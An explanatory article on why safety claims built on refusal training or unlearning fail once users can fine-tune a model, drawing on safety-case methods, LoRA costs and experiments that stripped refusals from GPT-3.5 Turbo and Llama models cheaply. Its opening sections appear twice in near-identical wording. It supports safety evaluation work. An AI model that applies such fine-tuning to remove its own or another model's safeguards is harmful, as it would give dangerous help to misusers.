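# Fine-Tuning Access and Safety Claims Based on Refusal Training or Unlearning

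## Safety arguments, refusal training, unlearning and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a comparatively small dataset. Businesses use it to adapt a general language model to their own work. Developers often defend the release of a model on the grounds that they trained it to decline harmful requests (refusal training) or removed dangerous knowledge from it (unlearning). Fine-tuning matters for safety because both protections lie in the model's parameters, the numerical values learned in training, and fine-tuning changes those values.

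A developer might put several thousand harmful requests to a new model, find that it refuses nearly all of them, conclude that it is safe, and publish it for download. A week later, someone could run a short fine-tuning job on a downloaded copy and get it to answer the requests that the original refused. Researchers have produced this outcome many times. The test result would still be accurate for the original model, which still refuses, but it wouldn't support the developer's conclusion, because users can turn that model into one the developer never tested.

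### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries write out this kind of reasoning in a document called a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the same definition to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

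The claim in a safety case is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model is safe to offer to the public". The evidence is what the developer has found, for instance by testing. The argument explains why a person who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim. Similarly, in a criminal trial, fingerprints are evidence, but the prosecutor still has to argue to the jury that they point to guilt.

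*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two important components, an objective and a scope. The objective states how much risk is acceptable. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can access the model and how. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for a current system, the scope is access by anyone with a free account through an API (a service that passes requests to a model on the provider's machines). If the developer later published the model's weights, the old safety case would not cover the release, even if every sentence in it were still true. The paper also places the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer should presume the system unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe.

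Buhl and colleagues report the objection that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, give the standard cautionary example, the Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for thirty years, so the safety case merely documented what people already believed.

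### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

One remedy for that habit is to build the argument around reasons to doubt it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, set out a method for this in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They first called it eliminative induction, after a principle of Francis Bacon's, and later eliminative argumentation. Its basic unit is the defeater, a reason to doubt some part of the argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) also uses defeaters, to make explicit how an AI safety case could fail.

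There are three kinds of defeaters. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, illustrates all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

- A **rebutting** defeater contradicts the claim. Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety cannot fly.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat. Tweety may well fly, but the reason given for thinking so is false.
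- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the inference. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a chick. The evidence is true, and the conclusion no longer follows from it.

In the opening case, the developer argued that the model is safe to release because it refused nearly every harmful request in testing. A released copy that gives harmful help would rebut the claim. Mistakenly scoring evasive but useful answers as refusals would undermine the evidence, as would accidentally testing one version and releasing another. The possibility of fine-tuning is an undercutting defeater. It leaves the test results intact but removes the justification for inferring that a model which refuses in testing will refuse in use. A reviewer can therefore find no errors in a refusal evaluation and still have no reason to believe the claim.

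In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as evidence or argument removes defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that none of a program's four blocks of code contains an error so gross that it would show up every time the block ran. Each block supplies one possible rebutting defeater. A single test runs three of the blocks and reveals no such error, so confidence with respect to these defeaters rises from zero out of four to three out of four. They insist that this is not 75%. The figure only counts the defeaters removed, so it doesn't give the probability that the fourth block is sound.

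Evidence strengthens a safety argument only if it removes a doubt. Goodenough and colleagues point out that if 15,000 successful tests are enough to remove a doubt about the failure rate, another 15,000 add nothing. Similarly, a developer who doubles the number of harmful requests put to the unmodified model may learn more about that model, but does not reduce the doubt about whether fine-tuning would undo its refusals.

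The method's inventors acknowledge that the counting has weaknesses. If they had divided the same program by execution paths instead of blocks, the same test would have scored one out of two. Some defeaters are also much more likely than others, and no list of defeaters is ever complete. I would therefore put little weight on the score and treat the list of remaining doubts as the useful result.

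## Safety arguments, refusal training, unlearning and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a comparatively small dataset. Businesses use it to adapt a general language model to their own work. It matters for safety because developers often defend releasing a model by saying that they trained it to decline harmful requests (refusal training) or that they removed dangerous knowledge from it afterwards (unlearning). Both protections lie in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and fine-tuning changes those numbers.

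A developer might test a new model with several thousand harmful requests, find that it refuses nearly all of them, conclude that it is safe, and publish it for download. A user could then run a short fine-tuning job on a downloaded copy and get answers to the requests that the original refused. Researchers have produced this outcome many times. The test result was accurate for the original model, but it did not justify the developer's conclusion, because users could turn that model into one the developer had not tested.

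### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries write out this kind of reasoning in a document called a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the same definition to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

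The claim in a safety case is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model is safe to offer to the public". The evidence is what the developer has found, for instance by testing. The argument explains why someone who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim. Similarly, in a criminal trial, fingerprints are evidence, but the prosecutor still has to persuade the jury that they point to guilt.

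Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add two relevant components: the objective, which states how much risk is acceptable, and the scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can access the model and how. In their sketch of a safety case for a current system, anyone with a free account can reach the model through an API (a service that passes requests to a model on the provider's machines). If the developer later published the model's weights, the old safety case would not cover the release, even if every sentence in it were still true. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer should presume the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

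Buhl and colleagues report the objection that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) gives the cautionary example of the Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for thirty years, so the safety case merely documented what people already believed.

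### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

One remedy for that habit is to build the argument around doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, set out a method for doing this in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They first called it eliminative induction, after a principle of Francis Bacon's, and later eliminative argumentation. The method is built from defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) also uses defeaters, to make explicit how an AI safety case could fail.

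Defeaters come in three kinds. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, illustrates all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety cannot fly.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat. Tweety may well fly, but the reason for thinking so is false.
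- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a chick. The evidence is true, and the conclusion no longer follows from it.

The developer in the opening case argued that the model was safe to release because it refused nearly every harmful request in testing. A released copy that gives harmful help would rebut that claim. Counting evasive but useful answers as refusals, or testing a different version from the one released, would undermine the evidence. The possibility of fine-tuning is an undercutting defeater. Even if the test results are accurate, it removes the grounds for inferring that a model that refuses in testing will refuse in use. A reviewer can therefore find no errors in a refusal evaluation and still lack a good reason to believe the claim.

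In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as evidence or argument removes defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with a program made of four blocks. The claim is that no block contains an error so gross that it would show up every time the block ran. Any of the blocks might contain such an error, so there are four possible rebutting defeaters. One test runs three of the blocks without trouble, which raises confidence with respect to these defeaters from zero out of four to three out of four. This figure counts the doubts the test has removed. It is not equivalent to 75%, and it gives no probability that the fourth block is sound.

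Evidence therefore counts only if it removes a doubt. Goodenough and colleagues point out that if 15,000 successful tests are enough to remove a doubt about the failure rate, another 15,000 add nothing. Similarly, a developer who tests the unmodified model's refusals on twice as many harmful requests may learn more about that model, but this does not reduce the doubt about fine-tuning.

The method's inventors openly acknowledge that the counting has weaknesses. If they had divided the same program by execution paths instead of blocks, the same test would have scored one out of two. Some defeaters are also far more likely than others, and no list of defeaters is complete. The score is probably the least useful part of the method for a reviewer, who most needs the list of remaining doubts.

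When a defeater turns out to be true, such as a system occasionally failing in the cold, engineers can repair the system or restrict the claim to temperatures above freezing. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, also allows them to leave the defeater unresolved and accept reduced confidence. For frontier AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its makers have either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as residual doubt. Applied to fine-tuning, repair would mean making refusals survive further training. Restriction would mean limiting the claim to the unmodified model, which is easy to support but of little use unless someone can keep the model unmodified.

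### What refusal training and unlearning change

A language model is a network of parameters, or weights, that turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Leading models can have more than a trillion parameters and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The model acquires knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or software at this stage because that knowledge helps it predict text about them. This knowledge is spread over many weights in ways that researchers can only partly trace.

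A pretrained model continues text and has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers train it to refuse during post-training, which uses far less data than pretraining. One common method trains the model to predict refusals to harmful requests. In another, the model writes several answers, human raters or a second model score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Both methods make a refusal much more likely than a helpful reply after a harmful request. Neither is designed to erase the knowledge needed for the helpful reply, and much of that knowledge is also needed to answer harmless questions.

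Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer typically assembles one set of material for the model to forget and another for it to retain. Some methods train the model to predict the first set badly while maintaining its performance on the second. Others disrupt the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, when the text concerns the forbidden topic. Still others edit particular weights directly. Developers then usually judge success by asking the model questions about the topic and counting wrong answers. But a model may answer wrongly either because the knowledge is gone or because it no longer retrieves knowledge that is still in its weights. Experiments with later fine-tuning suggest that the second explanation is often correct.

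Refusal training supports the claim that a model *will not* help with something dangerous, while unlearning is meant to support the stronger claim that it *cannot*. If the stronger claim is true, a user who overcomes the model's refusals still can't get that help from it.

### Why fine-tuning is cheap

Fine-tuning repeats a short cycle. The trainer supplies a prompt and the desired answer, and software computes the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. The software then calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. Refusal training also uses steps of this kind. They work the same way whatever the answer contains, so further fine-tuning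 can make refusals improbable again.

The trainer also starts from a model that already writes fluently and holds a great deal of knowledge, so there is no need to repeat pretraining. But adjusting billions of weights at once still took a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided most of that memory use with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

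Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change all d × k entries of a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA instead uses W₀ + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. Training changes only B and A, which together have r × (d + k) entries. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size that occurs in OpenAI's GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, LoRA adjusts 98,304, or roughly 0.07% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins.

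Because Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, the trained parameters could number as few as 0.01% of GPT-3's 175 billion. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Higher-rank adapters have more parameters. According to Thinking Machines Lab, an adapter for Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters at rank 1 (some 0.04% of the model's size) and 700 million at rank 256 (around 9%).

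The saving in computation is smaller, about a third according to Hugging Face's software guide *LoRA Without Regret*, because the whole model still has to run at every step. The hardware requirement matters more for access, though. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, whereas LoRA needs a set-up only slightly larger than running it does. Anyone equipped to run an open-weight model therefore has most of the hardware needed to retrain it with LoRA.

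LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but it falls behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity. This limit offers little protection against fine-tuning that changes a behavior such as refusal. It could offer more when someone wants to teach a model a large body of material on a subject it has never learned.

### A fine-tuning API and open weights

Adapters also make it practical for a company to sell fine-tuning as a service. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes as full copies, but 354 gigabytes as one shared model with a hundred adapters. In a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads training examples, the provider trains the model and keeps its weights on its own machines, and the customer uses the result over the internet.

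This arrangement gives the provider several chances to intervene. It can inspect the training data and reject the job, or test the finished model before the customer may use it. Once the model is in service, the provider can monitor and filter requests and answers, suspend the customer or delete the customised version. These checks may fail, and a customer with bad intentions has every reason to make the data look innocent, but a safety case for an API can still cite the checks as evidence. An API provider can also use every layer of the defence in depth that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes, which combines safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release so that the failure of one does less damage.

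A developer who publishes the weights loses most of those options when someone downloads the model. The developer does not see who fine-tunes it, on what data or for what purpose. It can supply filters with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off. The developer also cannot recall the model. The same paper gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI withdrew it, existing copies would still work. An adapter that removes a safeguard is also a small file that is easy to share, so anyone with the same base model can use one that someone else has made.

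*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a developer planning an open release has to consider the many possible modified versions of the model. Some users will fine-tune it, while others will merge it with another model, prune it or edit its weights. An API provider can claim that its model is safe as long as nobody modifies it, and can enforce that condition, if necessary by offering no fine-tuning. A developer that releases the weights cannot enforce it.

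## Stating the claim and who can change the model

The claim "this model is safe to release" is hard to test because it doesn't specify the harm or the version of the model. People who can fine-tune the model will use altered versions of it, so the version matters. A little notation makes the claim precise enough for a critic to disprove it.

Let θ stand for the weights of the released model and H(θ) for the harm that a person can obtain from it. H could be an expected number of deaths per year, though in practice developers mostly rely on a test score that stands in for the harm. Tests of the released model estimate H(θ). Now suppose the person can also fine-tune the model within a budget b, which covers data, computing power, skill and time. The models that this person could produce form a set, A(θ, b). The developer needs to show that even the most harmful model in the set stays below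 a threshold T:

max { H(θ′) : θ′ ∈ A(θ, b) } < T

If the person cannot train the model, the set contains only θ, and the claim becomes H(θ) < T, which ordinary testing addresses. A larger budget adds models to the set and removes none, so the maximum can rise but not fall. A claim that holds against $10,000 worth of fine-tuning therefore also holds against $100 worth, but one that holds against $100 worth may not hold against $10,000 worth.

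*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) has a similar set-up. A developer releases weights with a safeguard, an adversary with limited computing power modifies them, and the developer wants the safety score to stay high afterwards. The paper gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a limit. It excludes adversaries who would use a significant fraction of the computing power used in pretraining, because they could train their own model without safeguards. Some cap is necessary because, with unlimited computing power, A(θ, b) would contain nearly any model anyone could build, and the claim would fail for reasons unrelated to the release.

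### Why more prompts do not help

H(θ) is already a maximum, taken over everything a person could type. Testers can only try a sample of prompts, so the worst behavior they find is a lower bound on H(θ). Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Since a person may also leave the model as it is, θ belongs to A(θ, b), and three quantities fall in order:

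worst result found by prompting ≤ H(θ) ≤ max { H(θ′) : θ′ ∈ A(θ, b) }

Testing more prompts can bring the left-hand figure closer to H(θ), but it gives no information about the distance between H(θ) and the maximum, because every prompt is run on the same weights.

That distance can be large. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and measured the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of proxies for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The method that best balanced unlearning with general ability cut accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised accuracy only to 28%, while the best of six attacks on the weights or internal activations raised it to 66%. Multiple-choice accuracy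 does not directly measure harm, but a developer who tested this model only with prompts would have badly underestimated what a downloader could recover.

### Doubt and disproof

Fine-tuning access undercuts the inference from "the tested model refuses" to "users cannot obtain harm", even before anyone has used that access. A successful demonstration on the same model rebuts the claim itself, because someone has found a θ′ in A(θ, b) with H(θ′) ≥ T.

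A reviewer should check that a supposed rebuttal meets these conditions. If the experimenters used another company's model, they have given a reason for doubt but no counterexample. If they spent more than b, the claim still stands, though b may be unrealistically low. If they measured only refusals and not harm, H(θ′) could still be below T, because a small model that has stopped refusing may give useless answers to dangerous questions.

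The developer can answer the undercutting defeater with new evidence by having skilled people try to fine-tune the model to make it harmful. Alternatively, the developer can withhold fine-tuning access. After a valid rebuttal, the developer can only repair the model or narrow the claim. More refusals from the original model would not help in either case.

Failed attempts at fine-tuning are better evidence than refusals, but they don't prove the claim either. The testers reach only some of the models in A(θ, b), and a better-equipped attacker might reach others.

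### What each kind of access allows

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy for managing catastrophic risks, assumes different adversaries for different types of release. For closed deployments, Meta considers people who attack the model through prompts. For open weights and fine-tuning APIs, it also considers people who can change the model's behavior through continued training.

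A customer of a fine-tuning API can change a closed model's weights without having a copy of them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless write in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that threats from modified weights apply only to open-weight models, because users of closed models cannot access the weights. By contrast, Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API. They add that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke access.

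| Access | What the person can change | What the developer can still do | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Prompts | Filter, monitor, suspend users, update or withdraw the model | "The model refuses", if testers tried realistic prompt attacks; "the model cannot do this", if they tried hard to bring out the ability |
| Fine-tuning API | Prompts and, through the training data, the weights | Inspect training data, test or delete customised models, filter, monitor, suspend customers | "The model refuses", for the original only; for customised versions, claims about the model together with the provider's checks, if testers could fine-tune too; "cannot", if it holds after fine-tuning |
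| Downloaded weights | Prompts, weights, internal activations and any filters supplied with the model | Nothing to existing copies | Only claims that hold across A(θ, b) |
| Stolen weights | Prompts, weights and internal activations, with none of the provider's filters in the way | Secure the weights beforehand; very little afterwards | Claims about the hosted service, for its ordinary users; for the thief, only claims that hold across A(θ, b) |

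Because model weights can be stolen, even a chat-only service needs two arguments, one about the service and one about the security of the weights. Access to the weights allows the removal of most safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) notes in explaining its security measures. Developers can easily overlook the security argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, for example, explicitly excludes protection against theft. A thief who can break into a leading AI company probably also has a much larger b than the typical downloader. If the thief publishes the weights, everyone gains the same access.

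Changing the form of access therefore changes the claim, even if θ stays the same. The AI Security Institute lists offering a fine-tuning API among the significant system changes that call for new testing. Meta commits to updating its published risk report when a model moves from closed deployment to open release.

Independent testers need access that matches the claim they are testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort evaluators' access into black-box (prompts and outputs), grey-box (some view of the internals) and white-box, which includes the ability to fine-tune. They report that developers often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. An evaluator with only that access can test H(θ) but not the claim over A(θ, b), so a favourable outside report on a model with a fine-tuning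 API may not address the main doubt.

### A published case built on safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms of safety case for misuse. An inability case rests on the limits of what the model can do, while a control case rests on measures that stop people from misusing a model that has dangerous capabilities. Each form has a detailed published example, and the two examples treat fine-tuning very differently.

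In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant that a developer serves through an API. They assume that without safeguards the assistant would meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm. The adversary is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer relies on refusal training, identity checks, filters on requests and answers, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily updates that fix those weaknesses.

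A red team, people whom the developer pays to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how long this takes and uses the result in a risk model. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The novice has the same chance of success after r answers in both cases, but getting those answers takes longer with safeguards, and the developer estimates how many novices would give up first.

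Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a novice needs 200 answers and can get 10 a day, and that evading the safeguards adds 60 days. The attempt then takes 80 days instead of 20. If the novice could download the weights and remove the refusals in three days, the attempt would take 23 days, and E(r) would stay at three days however many more answers the novice needed. If someone else had already made an adapter that removes the refusals, E(r) would be close to zero. A fine-tuning API might not reduce E(r) as much, because the provider's filters and bans could remain in place.

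Clymer and colleagues do not discuss fine-tuning by customers. Their argument assumes in several places that only the developer changes the weights:

- The red team may submit any input but does no training. Clymer and colleagues require it to have at least as much access to the model as novices will have, so under their own rule this evaluation would be inadequate for a service that offers fine-tuning.
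- They claim that the safeguards in the evaluation are a conservative stand-in for those in use. A customer whose fine-tuning weakens refusals is using weaker safeguards than the red team faced.
- They claim that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment, partly because no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Fine-tuning access makes that hard to maintain.
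- They give the developer a month to correct a deployment that is becoming too risky, if necessary by restricting access. In their example simulation, three months pass between the appearance of a method that defeats every safeguard and the point where risk crosses the threshold. A developer cannot use that time to restrict access to weights people have already downloaded.

The paper concerns an assistant behind an API, so none of this is an error in it. The danger is that a developer might copy the argument, along with these assumptions, into a safety case for a fine-tuning service or an open release.

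### A published case built on inability

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans and colleagues argue that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because, even without safeguards, it lacks the necessary ability. Removing refusals therefore does not weaken this argument.

The template starts with a risk, for example that the system might help a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses hacking exercises that stand in for this work and measures how people at different skill levels perform on them. The claim is that the system does not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience.

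Fine-tuning can still threaten this claim because it may improve the system's hacking ability. Goemans and colleagues treat this as part of elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. Under the most demanding standard, evaluators fine-tune the model on relevant data and improve its prompts and tools until further work brings diminishing returns. They therefore explore part of A(θ, b) themselves. How thoroughly they must do so depends on the adversary. The technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks, while the best-resourced states may spend between $10 million and $1 billion on a multi-year operation.

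Goemans and colleagues also identify the main defeater for this evidence. A state might fine-tune the system on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the evaluators have never seen, and get better results than the evaluators did. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that some improvement beyond the evaluators' best result would still be tolerable. This is sensible, but the developer then has to estimate how much difference the better data could make.

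For new kinds of cyberattack, which no one can test for in advance, the template does assume that the developer controls the model and will monitor its use and take it offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this would not work for an open release, and they suggest that risk modelling for such a release needs more foresight. They ask developers to specify whether the system is open source or available through an API. An inability case for open weights has to allow for fine-tuning data and methods that appear after the release.

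### What the claim must name

The AI Security Institute's principles ask developers to state which threat actors they have considered and what they have assumed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a related rule for testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the methods must match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, and the code gives fine-tuning as an example. For a claim about a model that others can change, a reviewer needs seven details:

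- the harm, and the test that stands in for it
- the actor, including the kind of access this person has
- the actor's skill, both in the dangerous subject and in training models
- the data available for fine-tuning, public or private
- the computing power, as a cost or an amount of processor time
- the time available, and the date until which the claim should hold
- the threshold, with a reason for placing it there

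The actor's skill, data, computing power and time make up b. If the developer leaves one of them out, a critic cannot tell whether a given attack falls within A(θ, b), and the developer can dismiss any unfavorable result as unrealistic.

A developer could use the cyber template's actor to turn "this model is safe to release" into a testable claim: "For one year after release, a data analyst with no security training, using public data, $1,000 of computing and four weeks, cannot fine-tune this model into one that helps the analyst match the apprentice's score on our vulnerability tests." An analyst who reached that score after spending $800 and three weeks would disprove the claim. If reaching it took $50,000, the claim would stand, but the developer would have to explain why attackers with $50,000 are not a concern.

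## Testing whether refusal survives fine-tuning

A developer who relies on refusals cannot test every model in A(θ, b), the set of models that a person could make by fine-tuning within the budget b. But the developer can make some of these models and test how the worst of those behaves.

### The test procedure

1. Put a set of harmful requests to the unmodified model and score its answers. Give the same model a test of general ability.
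2. Fine-tune a copy of the model within a stated budget of data, computing power, skill and time.
3. Repeat both tests on the copy, using harmful requests that did not appear in its training data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other data, methods and settings. Set aside any copy that has lost too much ability, and report the worst score among the rest.

Searching answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is one way to count refusals, but it doesn't show whether the remaining answers are useful. They may be nonsense, or too vague to help anyone. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. *TamperBench* measures general ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects.

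Call the StrongREJECT score S and the MMLU-Pro score U. If the tester makes copies θ₁ to θₙ and tolerates a 10% loss of ability, the reported result is

max { S(θᵢ) : U(θᵢ) ≥ 0.9 × U(θ) }

A model that scored 45% on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning would have to score at least 40.5% afterward to count. Every copy belongs to A(θ, b), so the result is a lower bound on the worst case.

The score also depends on the grader. Hossain and colleagues scored the same kinds of answers with two versions of StrongREJECT. One uses a general-purpose model to apply a rubric, and the other is a small model trained to score answers. After malicious tampering, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 with the first and 0.76 with the second. A safety case with a threshold of 0.8 therefore has to name the version it uses.

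### Why the test must measure ability too

Aggressive fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it stops refusing requests but can no longer give useful help. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that maximized Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score, without regard to ability, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Guessing would have scored about 10%. The damaged model looked very harmful on StrongREJECT, but it would probably have been little help to a criminal.

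A tester who ignores ability can also make the opposite mistake, taking a less capable model for one that resists tampering better. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but the two refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%. The small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

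Changes in MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT had a correlation of only −0.39 across 48 combinations of model and attack, so neither measurement can stand in for the other. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for some other abilities. When it fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one set of coding problems also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. But it had no correlation with a test of biology research skills. A developer whose safety case concerns biological weapons should test those skills directly, because a copy that fails the MMLU-Pro limit might still be dangerous.

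### Why one fine-tuning run is not enough

A single fine-tuning run can give a badly misleading result. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same ten examples for different lengths of time. The model gave clearly harmful answers to 7% of test requests after the shortest run they reported, and to 87% after a run about three times as long. A developer who tested only the shortest run could have reported that refusals largely survived.

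When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary data, more training did not reliably make it more harmful, probably because it overfit the training examples and its answers got worse. The most damaging settings differ from case to case, so the tester has to search for them rather than simply choose the longest run.

### The first results

Qi and colleagues ran the experiment that made this problem widely known. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning, for this model and for Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat.

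| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| An ordinary public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| A second ordinary public dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The models had learned to comply in general, not just memorised answers, since the harmful examples did not overlap with the test requests. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten examples took only five weight updates, although its safety training had used thousands of examples or more.

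The last two rows cover fine-tuning by people who mean no harm. The datasets contained everyday instructions and answers, and the training followed Meta's official guidance for Llama, yet both models refused less often afterwards. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. They give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students and assumes that the original safeguards still work. Because the company never tried to remove them, it may see no reason to test whether they were lost.

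The loss also varied by category. In every experiment with ordinary data, the models became especially willing to help with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. An average over all categories could therefore hide a large loss in the category that matters most to a safety case.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses 91.8% of the time. Mixing 100 examples of refusals into the training data lowered that rate to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Qi and colleagues also showed that a customer can hide harmful intent both from checks on the training data and from tests of the finished model. They told OpenAI about their results before publication, and the company may have changed its service since then. The experiment is still good evidence about how fragile refusals are, but it does not measure how any current fine-tuning API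 behaves.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tested Llama 2-Chat 70B, then the most capable open-weight model. Using one GPU and less than $200, they trained an adapter on harmful requests and answers. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the modified one refused five (0.6%). To count the modified model's refusals, the researchers searched for stock phrases, then added the refusals the search had missed after a person read every answer. The modified model also mostly stopped refusing requests involving copyright violations, although they had not trained it on those.

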